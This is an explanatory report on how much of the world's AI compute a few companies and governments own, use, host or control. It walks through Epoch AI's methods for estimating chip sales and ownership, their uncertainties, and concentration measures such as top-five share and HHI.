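# Concentration of the world's AI compute among a few companies and governments

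## What AI compute is and what it means to hold it

AI compute is the capacity of specialized chips to carry out the calculations behind artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. Their share of ownership doesn't measure how much control they have, because the company that owns a chip is often not the one that runs programs on it, and governments have powers over both companies.

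### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-center processor that performs many multiplications and additions at the same time. An AI model consists of billions of numbers. To produce an output, the chip multiplies an input by those numbers, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which developed from video-game hardware), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard chip for some years, cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A single AI chip at full load now draws around 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven.

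Developers need this arithmetic for both training and inference. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's numbers to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

Training makes large clusters necessary. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a round number chosen for illustration, would take one H100 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or roughly 1,600 years. If 100,000 H100s shared the work perfectly, it would take about six days. Real clusters fall well short of top speed because each chip holds only part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others. Builders therefore pack the chips close together and join them with very fast network links. Larger sites make it easier to train more capable models, and Epoch AI calculates that the record for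 the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Inference needs fewer chips at any one site than training does. A small group of chips can answer a given user, and the owner can spread such groups across many data centers. But inference runs continuously, and the compute it needs grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. OpenAI, which serves around a billion people, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A year earlier, research and development had used the larger share. Nvidia's chief executive wrote in the company's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload across the industry. The same chips can usually do either job, so a company with a large fleet for serving customers can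 switch part of it to training, as far as the network connecting the chips allows.

### From the designer to the host country

Making an AI chip involves several companies. Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, ahead of Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of these companies own no chip factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. TSMC buys its most intricate machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes them, and combines each processor with fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

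Server assemblers, which are contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai or Wistron, then build the chips into servers and racks. They complicate the sales statistics because Nvidia and other vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which Epoch AI points out can be an assembler. A chip counted as sold may therefore still be months away from use.

The owner is usually a hyperscaler, one of the largest data-center companies. In American usage, the word generally refers to the five named above. All of them except Meta run large cloud businesses, which rent computers to other firms. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips; CoreWeave is the largest, and others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Chinese companies, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories also own part of the stock. Nvidia uses the label "sovereign AI" for compute projects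 that governments outside the United States promote. It put its sovereign AI business at over $30 billion in fiscal 2026, equal to roughly 15% of its $194 billion data-center revenue. The label is somewhat misleading, since companies rather than states appear to own most of these projects.

An owner may keep its chips for its own work or rent them to a tenant. The most important tenants here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which owns a vast fleet of chips, but it has to share them with Google's advertising, search and cloud businesses. Owners can also be tenants. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and passes some of it on to its own customers.

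Last in the sequence is the host country, on whose territory the data center stands and whose grid powers it.

### Five meanings of holding compute

The question "Who holds the compute?" has at least five reasonable answers: the party that owns the chips, the party that uses them, the state that hosts them, the state with legal authority over their owner, and whoever can cut off the supply of new ones. A chip at the data center in Abilene, Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate construction program, can illustrate the differences. As of November 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the site's capacity at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents (a unit that states a chip's top speed as a multiple of the H100's) and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. Nvidia designed the chips, TSMC made them, and Oracle delivered the first racks, which OpenAI says arrived in June 2025.

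Oracle owns the chips, but the land belongs to Lancium, according to Data Center Dynamics, and a company named Crusoe developed the campus. Ownership can be less clear when outside investors hold part of a data center through a joint venture, or when lenders have a claim on the chips as collateral. Epoch AI deliberately assigns such compute to the technology company in charge without applying strict legal tests. An owner can decide who gets the capacity next, once existing contracts allow it, including at sites still under construction. A planned expansion of the Abilene campus was first intended for OpenAI and Oracle, reportedly drew interest from Nvidia and Meta, and finally went to Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

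OpenAI uses the chips, so it decides which models they train and which customers they serve. Ownership statistics count all of Abilene as Oracle's and none as OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its sites at the end of 2025 while owning very little hardware. A company can also rent from a rival. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, which also develops frontier models. Using a chip gives the most immediate control over what it does, but that control lasts only as long as the contract.

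Questions of who owns compute and who uses it arise mostly between companies. States hold compute in other ways, which the popular word "sovereign" does little to distinguish. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes in a footnote that a sovereign capability can mean one located in a country, or one that is also owned by a domestic company or group. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) add a third criterion, the nationality of the firms that sell the chips. A country might do well on one of these criteria and badly on the others.

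The United States hosts the Abilene chips. Under the territorial principle in international law, a state may regulate conduct within its borders, and in practice a host can inspect a building, tax it or disconnect it from the grid. Compute is much more concentrated among host countries than among the companies that own it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the United States' share of the AI compute that has entered use since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. The United States thus hosts about as large a share as the five biggest owners hold together, the 71% given above. The similarity is a coincidence, since one figure measures where chips are and the other measures who owns them.

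A state's legal authority over the owner comes instead from the nationality principle, which lets a state make demands of its own companies wherever they operate. This adds little in Abilene, because Oracle is an American company on American soil, but it can add a great deal abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public information to identify who operated 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, either by running the facility or by providing cloud services from it. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the study used as a proxy for computing capacity. The estimate is rough. Data collection ended in 2024, Chinese projects are underreported, and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value, so the true American share of the sample could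 be higher. Still, it suggests that even when a government pays for a data center on its own territory, the company that runs it can be subject to US legal authority.

A government can have legal jurisdiction over a facility without being able to control it. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments may claim jurisdiction over the same facility, and that the outcome then depends on enforcement power, existing treaties and whether the company cooperates.

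The power to cut off supply belongs to the firms that make chips and their components, and to the governments that can give those firms orders. The main instrument is export controls, which require a government license to send listed goods abroad or to give access to them there. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since 2022, and together with several allies it also restricts the machines and memory needed to make such chips. Buyers' governments can also block the trade. Nvidia reported that by the end of fiscal 2026 it could not effectively compete in China's data-center market, which it attributed to both American licensing and Beijing's encouragement of domestic suppliers. A chip already installed in Texas would keep running regardless of export licenses or an interruption at TSMC's plants in Taiwan, but such an interruption would make it hard for Oracle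 to replace that chip or buy more.

### Stock, flow and two measures of concentration

This last point depends on the distinction between stock and flow. The stock is all the chips that exist on a given date, and the flow is the chips added during a period. At Abilene the stock was about 764,000 H100-equivalents on September 10, 2026 and about 1,019,000 on November 1, so the flow over those seven weeks was about 255,000. (Oracle had not announced the second date; Epoch AI inferred it from the pace of earlier buildings.) Estimates of the world's stock usually add up all deliveries to date. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, and some of the total is always awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

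Export controls mainly affect the flow of new chips, whereas ownership, hosting and legal authority also affect the existing stock. AI compute grows too quickly for a country that loses its supply to live off its existing chips for years, as it could in a slow-growing industry. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a country that holds 10% of it and can buy no more will hold 4% after one year and 1.6% after two, even if it keeps every chip.

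The top-five share, the combined percentage held by the five largest holders, is the simplest measure of how concentrated any of these holdings is. It is easy to understand and needs little data, but it doesn't show how evenly that share is divided among the five.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes that balance into account. One squares each holder's percentage share and adds up the squares. Suppose that company A owns 50% of all chips, B owns 30% and C owns 20%:

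HHI = 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one holder has everything, and it approaches zero when very many small holders have equal shares. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American antitrust agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. The agencies use these thresholds to judge mergers between competing sellers, so they have no legal force when applied to a stock of chips and serve only as a comparison.

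The result also depends on whether holding compute means owning it or using it. If B rents its whole fleet to C, the index for ownership stays at 3,800, but A and C now use 50% each, so the index for use rises to 5,000. If B instead rents to thirty small tenants that use 1% each, the index for use falls to 2,930. Renting can therefore make use more or less concentrated than ownership, and it is impossible to tell which from ownership figures alone.

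The top-five share does not show how evenly compute is divided among the five, as two hypothetical cases illustrate. If five companies hold 14.2% each, their combined share is 71% and they contribute 1,008 points to the index. If one company holds 51% and four hold 5% each, the combined share is still 71%, but they contribute 2,701 points. The remaining 29% matters less, provided that no single holder has much of it. A hundred equal owners would add about 8 points, whereas a single owner would add 841.

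## Counting the world's AI chips

Calculating anyone's share of the world's AI compute requires a world total, which nobody publishes. Chip designers report revenue every quarter but seldom say how many chips they sold. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of chips from revenue where it can, and otherwise relies on company statements and analysts' estimates. It covers six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

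### From revenue to a number of chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that the company reports each quarter for data-center "compute". Most of this comes from chips and some from server parts. Nvidia reports networking equipment separately, and Epoch AI deducts a few percent for software and cloud services. It then divides the revenue among chip models, relying mainly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said, for example, that Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100's, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of data-center compute revenue in the next. Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives a number of chips:

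chips sold = compute revenue × the model's share ÷ average price

The H20, a weakened relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, makes a convenient example. Nvidia's compute revenue in fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI attributes about 13% of it to the H20, at an average price of about $12,200:

$102.3 billion × 0.13 ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips

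Analysts cited by Reuters in February 2025 estimated that about 1 million H20 chips shipped in 2024. Epoch AI's quarterly model gives about 963,000 for the calendar year, according to the data table in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

The agreement doesn't independently confirm the result, because Epoch AI consulted the same analysts' figures (a million chips for just over $12 billion) when it chose the price. The 13% is based partly on China's share of Nvidia's revenue, which may not have come entirely from H20s. The price range is also wide. The same revenue would mean 1.33 million H20s at $10,000 each, the low end for 2024, or 890,000 at $15,000.

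Price is also the least certain input for other Nvidia chips. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and a quoted price may cover a bare chip or a share of a complete server. One estimate put a server with eight H100s at 38% more than the chips alone. Dividing revenue by the price of a bare chip therefore overstates the count when Nvidia sells finished servers, but those seem to have brought in only about 20% of its data-center revenue in 2023, so the other server parts probably accounted for less than 10% of that revenue. For the GB200, a Blackwell product that Nvidia sells mostly in racks of 72 chips, estimates of the rack's price run from $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. After allowing for networking and for parts from other suppliers, Epoch AI chose a range of $33,000 to $42,000, which it describes as "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower one.

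### The test against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October of that year. Huang counted each Blackwell as two because its package contains two pieces of silicon, or dies. The usual method counts each package as one chip, which gives 3 million Blackwells.

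Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% more than disclosed, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% fewer. These errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips (6.84 million modeled, 7 million disclosed), but less so in computing capacity, because a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the peak speed of a Hopper. The modeled capacity is 10.65 million H100-equivalents (H100e), 7% below the 11.5 million implied by the disclosed chip counts.

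Epoch AI's estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell chips equals about 5 million dies, while Huang reported 6 million, a gap too large for rounding to explain. Epoch AI leaves the gap unresolved but suggests some causes. It may have credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper or set Blackwell prices too high in general. It also priced all Blackwells as the GB200 and GB300 versions, although Nvidia sells cheaper ones.

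The 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent roughly $9 billion in revenue, at about $29,000 each. If that money came from Blackwells at an average of $39,000, it would add about 220,000 of them, a little under half of the shortfall. For price alone to explain the whole shortfall, Blackwell prices would have to be 15% lower on average, which is below Epoch AI's range for both main models. If the Hopper revenue is first counted as Blackwell sales, prices would need to be only about 8% lower, which is within the range. A combination of causes is therefore more plausible than any single one.

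The closer match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy than it seems, because Epoch AI adjusted its estimate to fit Huang's total. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a programming error that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. Correcting it pushed the Hopper count above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the count almost to where it had been. The 15% error on Blackwell is a better guide to how far off the method can be.

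### Google, AMD and the Chinese designers

Google's TPUs have no public price, and Google doesn't report how many it acquires. It buys them from Broadcom, an American chip company that handles the physical design and orders production from TSMC, so Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. About 65% of this, or $13 billion, came from custom processors rather than networking chips. Google probably accounted for about 90% of the custom processor revenue, or roughly $12 billion.

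Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the chip's silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. Epoch AI estimates that the seventh-generation TPU sells for about $12,000. Two outside reports give similar figures, but one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean the same money bought 50% more chips.

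Estimates of computing capacity also depend on the mix of chip generations, because a new TPU can be many times faster than an old one. In January 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to new generations more quickly than Epoch had assumed. This correction and a revised figure for Broadcom's margins raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing capacity by 36%.

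Broadcom's accounts are also becoming harder to use for this purpose, because outsiders now have to divide one revenue figure among four large customers. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists growing shipments of TPUs for Google and Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

AMD reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from its ordinary server processors. It did disclose that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI uses that figure to estimate their share of AMD's data-center revenue in each quarter. Its estimates are 25–40% for the second quarter of 2025 and 40–53% for the third.

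Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and chooses among other people's estimates. For 2025, these range from 200,000 chips (U.S. Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, excluding those with silicon that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000 chips, or about 530,000 H100e. That is around 5% of the more than 10 million H100e that the six designers sold that year, so even a large error would hardly change the world total, though it would matter far more to an estimate of what China can make for itself.

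Cambricon, one of the smallest sellers, has the best-documented count. Its annual report lists sales of 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI uses revenue from cheap chips for small devices to estimate that they made up about 7,000 of these sales, leaving about 110,000 data-center chips.

### Amazon, the weakest estimate

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon installs the chips in its own data centers and rents them out, mainly to Anthropic. It does not report Trainium revenue separately for each quarter.

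Epoch AI first used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two Amazon campuses serving Anthropic held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It then had to guess what fraction of Amazon's fleet was on those campuses, and arrived at a total of about 2.5 million chips. Its January 2026 data table gave no range for Trainium2, but Epoch AI said in a note that it was relatively confident shipments had passed 2 million. The following month Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted that figure, cutting its estimate by 44%.

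Amazon's announcement settled the number for one chip. Its successor, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025, but as of February 2026 Epoch AI left it out for lack of evidence. Estimates of the older chips that Amazon added in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, but these chips are so slow that even 1 million would make up only about a fifth of Amazon's custom-chip capacity.

The database also omits some designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI believes these together account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It bases this on limited research into each company and on industry estimates of the supply of memory and packaging.

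### One unit for unlike chips

A count that treats an H20 and a Blackwell as equals would be of little use, so Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers the chip multiplies. Epoch AI chose it because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and, at the major laboratories, for training. A seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so the 963,000 H20s from 2024 count as about 144,000 H100e.

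Another unit, Total Processing Performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Epoch AI uses it to compare performance per dollar. The choice between the two units seldom matters, because a chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. It can matter when the published specifications are unreliable. Cambricon's main chip reportedly performs 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it equivalent to 0.26 of an H100, but also 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would make it equivalent to about 0.35.

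Both units measure peak arithmetic speed, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. To generate text, a chip has to keep reading the model's numbers from memory, and chips that share a model must also exchange results. The formula doesn't account for memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

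This weakness has grown more serious as the work has changed. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra reported in *AgentX* (August 2026) that inference traffic is now dominated by agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task over many steps and must keep a great deal of text in memory. In *Inference Performance Index* (2026), written for Epoch AI, Li proposed a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as speed. According to Nexithon Technologies' summary of the index, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic inference, but 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. The links between chips explain part of the difference. Each chip in a rack that joins 72 of them has about 1.9 times the capacity that the same silicon has in groups of eight.

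In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's sales data. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. On average, each H100e in the later total could therefore do about 77% more agentic work than one a year earlier.

The factor of 25 comes from a model of particular workloads and does not account for price. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared the cost of doing the same work on the H200 and on Blackwell chips. It put the cost penalty for using the H200 at roughly 50% for training and between one and five times for inference, depending on the workload. The H200 is a stronger competitor than the H100 because it has more memory, but the wide range for inference is a reason not to treat any single multiplier as a fixed property of a chip.

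### Whether the unit changes who looks largest

Nvidia leads other chip designers on every measure available from the sales data, but the size of its lead varies greatly from one measure to another. The table compares Nvidia with Google for the third quarter of 2025, using totals calculated from Epoch AI's January 2026 data.

| Measure | Nvidia | Google | Nvidia's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.03 million | 0.78 million | 1.3 |
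| H100e | 2.37 million | 0.80 million | 3.0 |
| Purchase cost | $39.5 billion | $3.6 billion | 11 |

The first row understates Nvidia's lead, because most of Google's chips that quarter were much slower than a Blackwell. The last row overstates it, because the price Nvidia's customers pay includes Nvidia's gross margin of around 75%, while the price Google pays for the chips it designs includes only Broadcom's smaller margin. Measuring compute by spending therefore understates how much companies with their own chips have.

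Tests of actual performance give similar results. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 and Google's TPUs match or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating text. But a cheaper chip can generate text at a lower cost while producing less of it, so this result doesn't show whose fleet has the greater capacity.

The choice of unit could change how owners rank. Suppose one company owns a million H100s and another owns 200,000 GB300s. Measured in H100e, the first has twice as much compute, 1 million against 500,000. But if one GB300 can do as much agentic inference as 25 H100s, the second has five times the first's capacity for that work. The ranking of real owners therefore depends partly on when they bought their chips. H100e is still the better unit for comparing owners' ability to train a large model, but a poor one for estimating how many agents they could run.

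### The world total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e, using Nvidia accounts that ran only to October. Epoch AI later replaced that figure with about 20 million H100e through the end of 2025. Most of the estimates for a single chip model in a single quarter have 90% ranges that span a factor of about two. Errors in separate estimates partly cancel in the total, but an error that affects many estimates, such as a wrong price for Blackwell, does not.

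Retired chips are a smaller worry. In the January data, Nvidia and Google chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total would be only 8% lower.

The published estimate of growth in AI computing capacity has fallen. Epoch AI first reported that global computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, doubling every seven months. But it had fitted that trend to the chips sold each quarter since 2022, so the figure described growth in new capacity rather than in the total. In October 2026, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* used only the period since 2024 and produced the current estimate of 2.5-fold a year. The older figure included 2023, when quarterly additions rose roughly sixfold as the H100 arrived and developers rushed to follow ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some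 signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

If sales grow 2.5-fold from a little over 10 million H100e in 2025, the six designers would sell roughly 25 million in 2026. That would bring the total to around 45 million by the end of the year, with most of the world's AI compute less than a year old.

Growth within a year is uneven, because each designer's output jumps when a new generation arrives. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from faster models. The third-quarter total nearly equaled the 2.2 million H100e of TPUs in Epoch AI's January data for the first ten months of 2025. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of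 a new model, the TPU 8i, in its third fiscal quarter. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of July. A comparison of the two designers' sales in mid-2026 would therefore include Google's jump but not Nvidia's upcoming one.

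## Dividing the chips among owners, and how wrong the result could be

Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the world total and are the hardest part to divide among owners, because Nvidia has many customers and doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset, launched in April 2026, divides the world's AI chips among the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI (now called SpaceXAI), Chinese customers as a group, and an "Other" category for the rest.

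### What Nvidia discloses about its customers

Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers. It put "large cloud service providers" at about 50% for the quarters that ended in January, April and July 2025, and "hyperscalers" at slightly over 50% for the quarter that ended in January 2026. Its chief financial officer said "hyperscalers" meant the top five.

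Epoch AI takes the earlier phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the later one to mean those four plus Meta, which has no cloud business. On that reading, the five companies accounted for around 60% of data-center revenue in most of 2025. If the earlier phrase already included Meta, their share was about 50%.

More recent accounts support Epoch AI's reading. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, hyperscale customers accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue, or 55%, according to S&P Global (2026). Hyperscale revenue grew 102% from a year earlier, while revenue from all other data-center customers grew 138%, to $40.3 billion. These growth rates imply that hyperscale revenue was about $24.1 billion out of $41.0 billion, or 59%, in the same quarter of 2025. That nearly matches the 60% Epoch AI inferred, provided Nvidia's new category covers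 the same five companies.

The fall from 59% to 55% was not steady. The investor Tom Tunguz quotes quarterly growth rates from Nvidia's chief financial officer that imply a hyperscale share of about 57% in the quarter to April 2026, well above the "slightly over 50%" of the quarter before. Either the share swings by several points from one quarter to the next, or the new category is broader than the old one. Nvidia also rounds loosely in its verbal statements. For example, Estrada (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the chief financial officer had said other customers made up about half of the data-center business in the July quarter, when their exact share was 45%.

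### Splitting the total by company

To divide the hyperscalers' purchases by company, Epoch AI starts with outside analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated, through January 2025, that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

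Epoch AI averages the two sources and converts the results into shares of data-center revenue, which made up about 88% of Nvidia's total in 2024. Meta's 9.5% of all revenue, for example, becomes 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11% of data-center revenue. Meta's planned purchases would give it a somewhat higher share. In January 2024 it said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, 50% more than Omdia estimated and about 12.5% of all Hoppers sold, but it never confirmed whether it did.

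Epoch AI had no comparable analyst estimates for 2025, so it adjusted the older ones to fit Nvidia's statements. It raised Meta's share because Meta's capital spending had grown too fast to fit easily with a constant share of Nvidia's sales. The table shows the resulting shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue.

| Company | Through 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
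| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |
| Together | about 53% | 59–60% |

The second column matters more, because more than half of the compute that existed at the end of 2025 was sold during that year. Most of the attribution is therefore extrapolated from analysts' work that ended at the start of 2025.

The figures for Google and Amazon are uncertain because both companies were rapidly expanding their use of their own chips and might have bought fewer of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks a share of 5% or less is unlikely for either. It cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that each had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, which alone would be about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. A share of 15% or more also seems unlikely because it would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

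Evidence on Oracle is thinner still. Before 2025 it consists mainly of one estimate from Omdia and a 2022 announcement that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of Nvidia chips. For 2025 Epoch AI relies on Oracle's capital spending, which was about half of Meta's but went mostly to equipment rather than buildings. It then checks the result against Oracle's largest project, the data center in Abilene. A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September, so about half of Oracle's new chips would have gone there, which is plausible. The check makes a share of 3% very unlikely but does not rule out 10%.

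### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue understates its share of the chips if it pays less per chip than other buyers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less than neoclouds for servers with Hopper and Blackwell chips.

Let P be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the market. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) per chip and everyone else pays P, so the average price is:

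h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price shows how many more chips they get for each dollar than the average price would suggest:

factor = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 50%, the two ends of the reported range give:

d = 5%: (1 − 0.025) ÷ 0.95 = 1.026

d = 10%: (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 1.056

Hyperscalers that provide 50% of the revenue therefore get between 51.3% and 52.8% of the chips. (The h in the average price is a share of chips rather than of revenue, but the difference changes the factor by less than half a percent.) The correction raises Microsoft's share from 21% to about 22%. An error of a few percentage points in the revenue share would change the result more.

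Epoch AI applies these corrected shares only to chips sold outside China, since American hyperscalers have no use for the weakened versions made for the Chinese market. It also assumes that every hyperscaler buys the same mix of old and new models as other customers, so it would underestimate the compute of a company that got Blackwells earlier than its rivals.

### Chips from other designers

Epoch AI credits all TPUs through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, including those that Anthropic rents. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Amazon disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which together with its older models come to about 1.1 million H100e. Meta and Microsoft also design chips, and Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of them, but the dataset leaves these out,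 so it slightly understates both companies' totals.

Crediting every TPU to Google will no longer be accurate in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom, according to Epoch AI. Epoch found no sign of deliveries before 2026. Broadcom's target for 2026 is one gigawatt. At about 1,700 watts per chip, including the surrounding equipment, that is roughly 600,000 seventh-generation TPUs, or 1.4 million H100e. If the world's stock reaches about 45 million H100e by the end of 2026, counting those chips as Google's would overstate its share by about 3 percentage points.

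For AMD, Epoch AI again relies on Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI is wary of this estimate because it gives two buyers about 80% of the chips, and for 2025 it uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

It estimates xAI's holdings differently, from the capacity of the company's two large data centers in Memphis, which was about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates that xAI was using 615,000 H100e at that time, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. The figures are compatible because xAI also had smaller sites elsewhere.

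### Who owned what at the end of 2025

The table divides the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 among their owners. The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rough calculations rather than Epoch AI's own medians.

| Owner | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | about 3.2 million | 16% |
| Amazon | about 2.6 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
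| Oracle | about 1.1 million | 5.5% |
| Chinese customers | just over 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Other | about 3.4 million | 17% |

The five hyperscalers together hold 71% of the total, or 14.2 million H100e. Subtracting 5 million for Google and 2.3 million for Meta leaves 6.9 million for the other three. Applying the 2025 revenue shares and a discount factor of 1.04 to the world's roughly 13 million H100e of Nvidia chips gives Microsoft 2.8 million, Amazon 1.2 million and Oracle about 1 million. Adding Amazon's own chips brings the three to 6.1 million, which is 0.8 million short. AMD chips account for part of the gap, and the table scales up all three companies' figures in proportion to close it. Microsoft's second place is fairly secure, but Amazon and Meta are too close to rank with confidence.

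According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google leads only because of its own chips, which provide around three-quarters of its compute. If only Nvidia chips were counted, Google would be well behind Microsoft.

The top five owners' share of the stock has risen from 63% early in 2024 to 71% today, but it will rise much further only if they start buying a larger part of each year's output. The stock in early 2024 was only about 2.5 million H100e, compared with 20 million today, so it has little effect on the current share. To reach 71%, the five must have acquired about 72% of everything sold in between, which means their share of the stock has nearly caught up with their share of new purchases.

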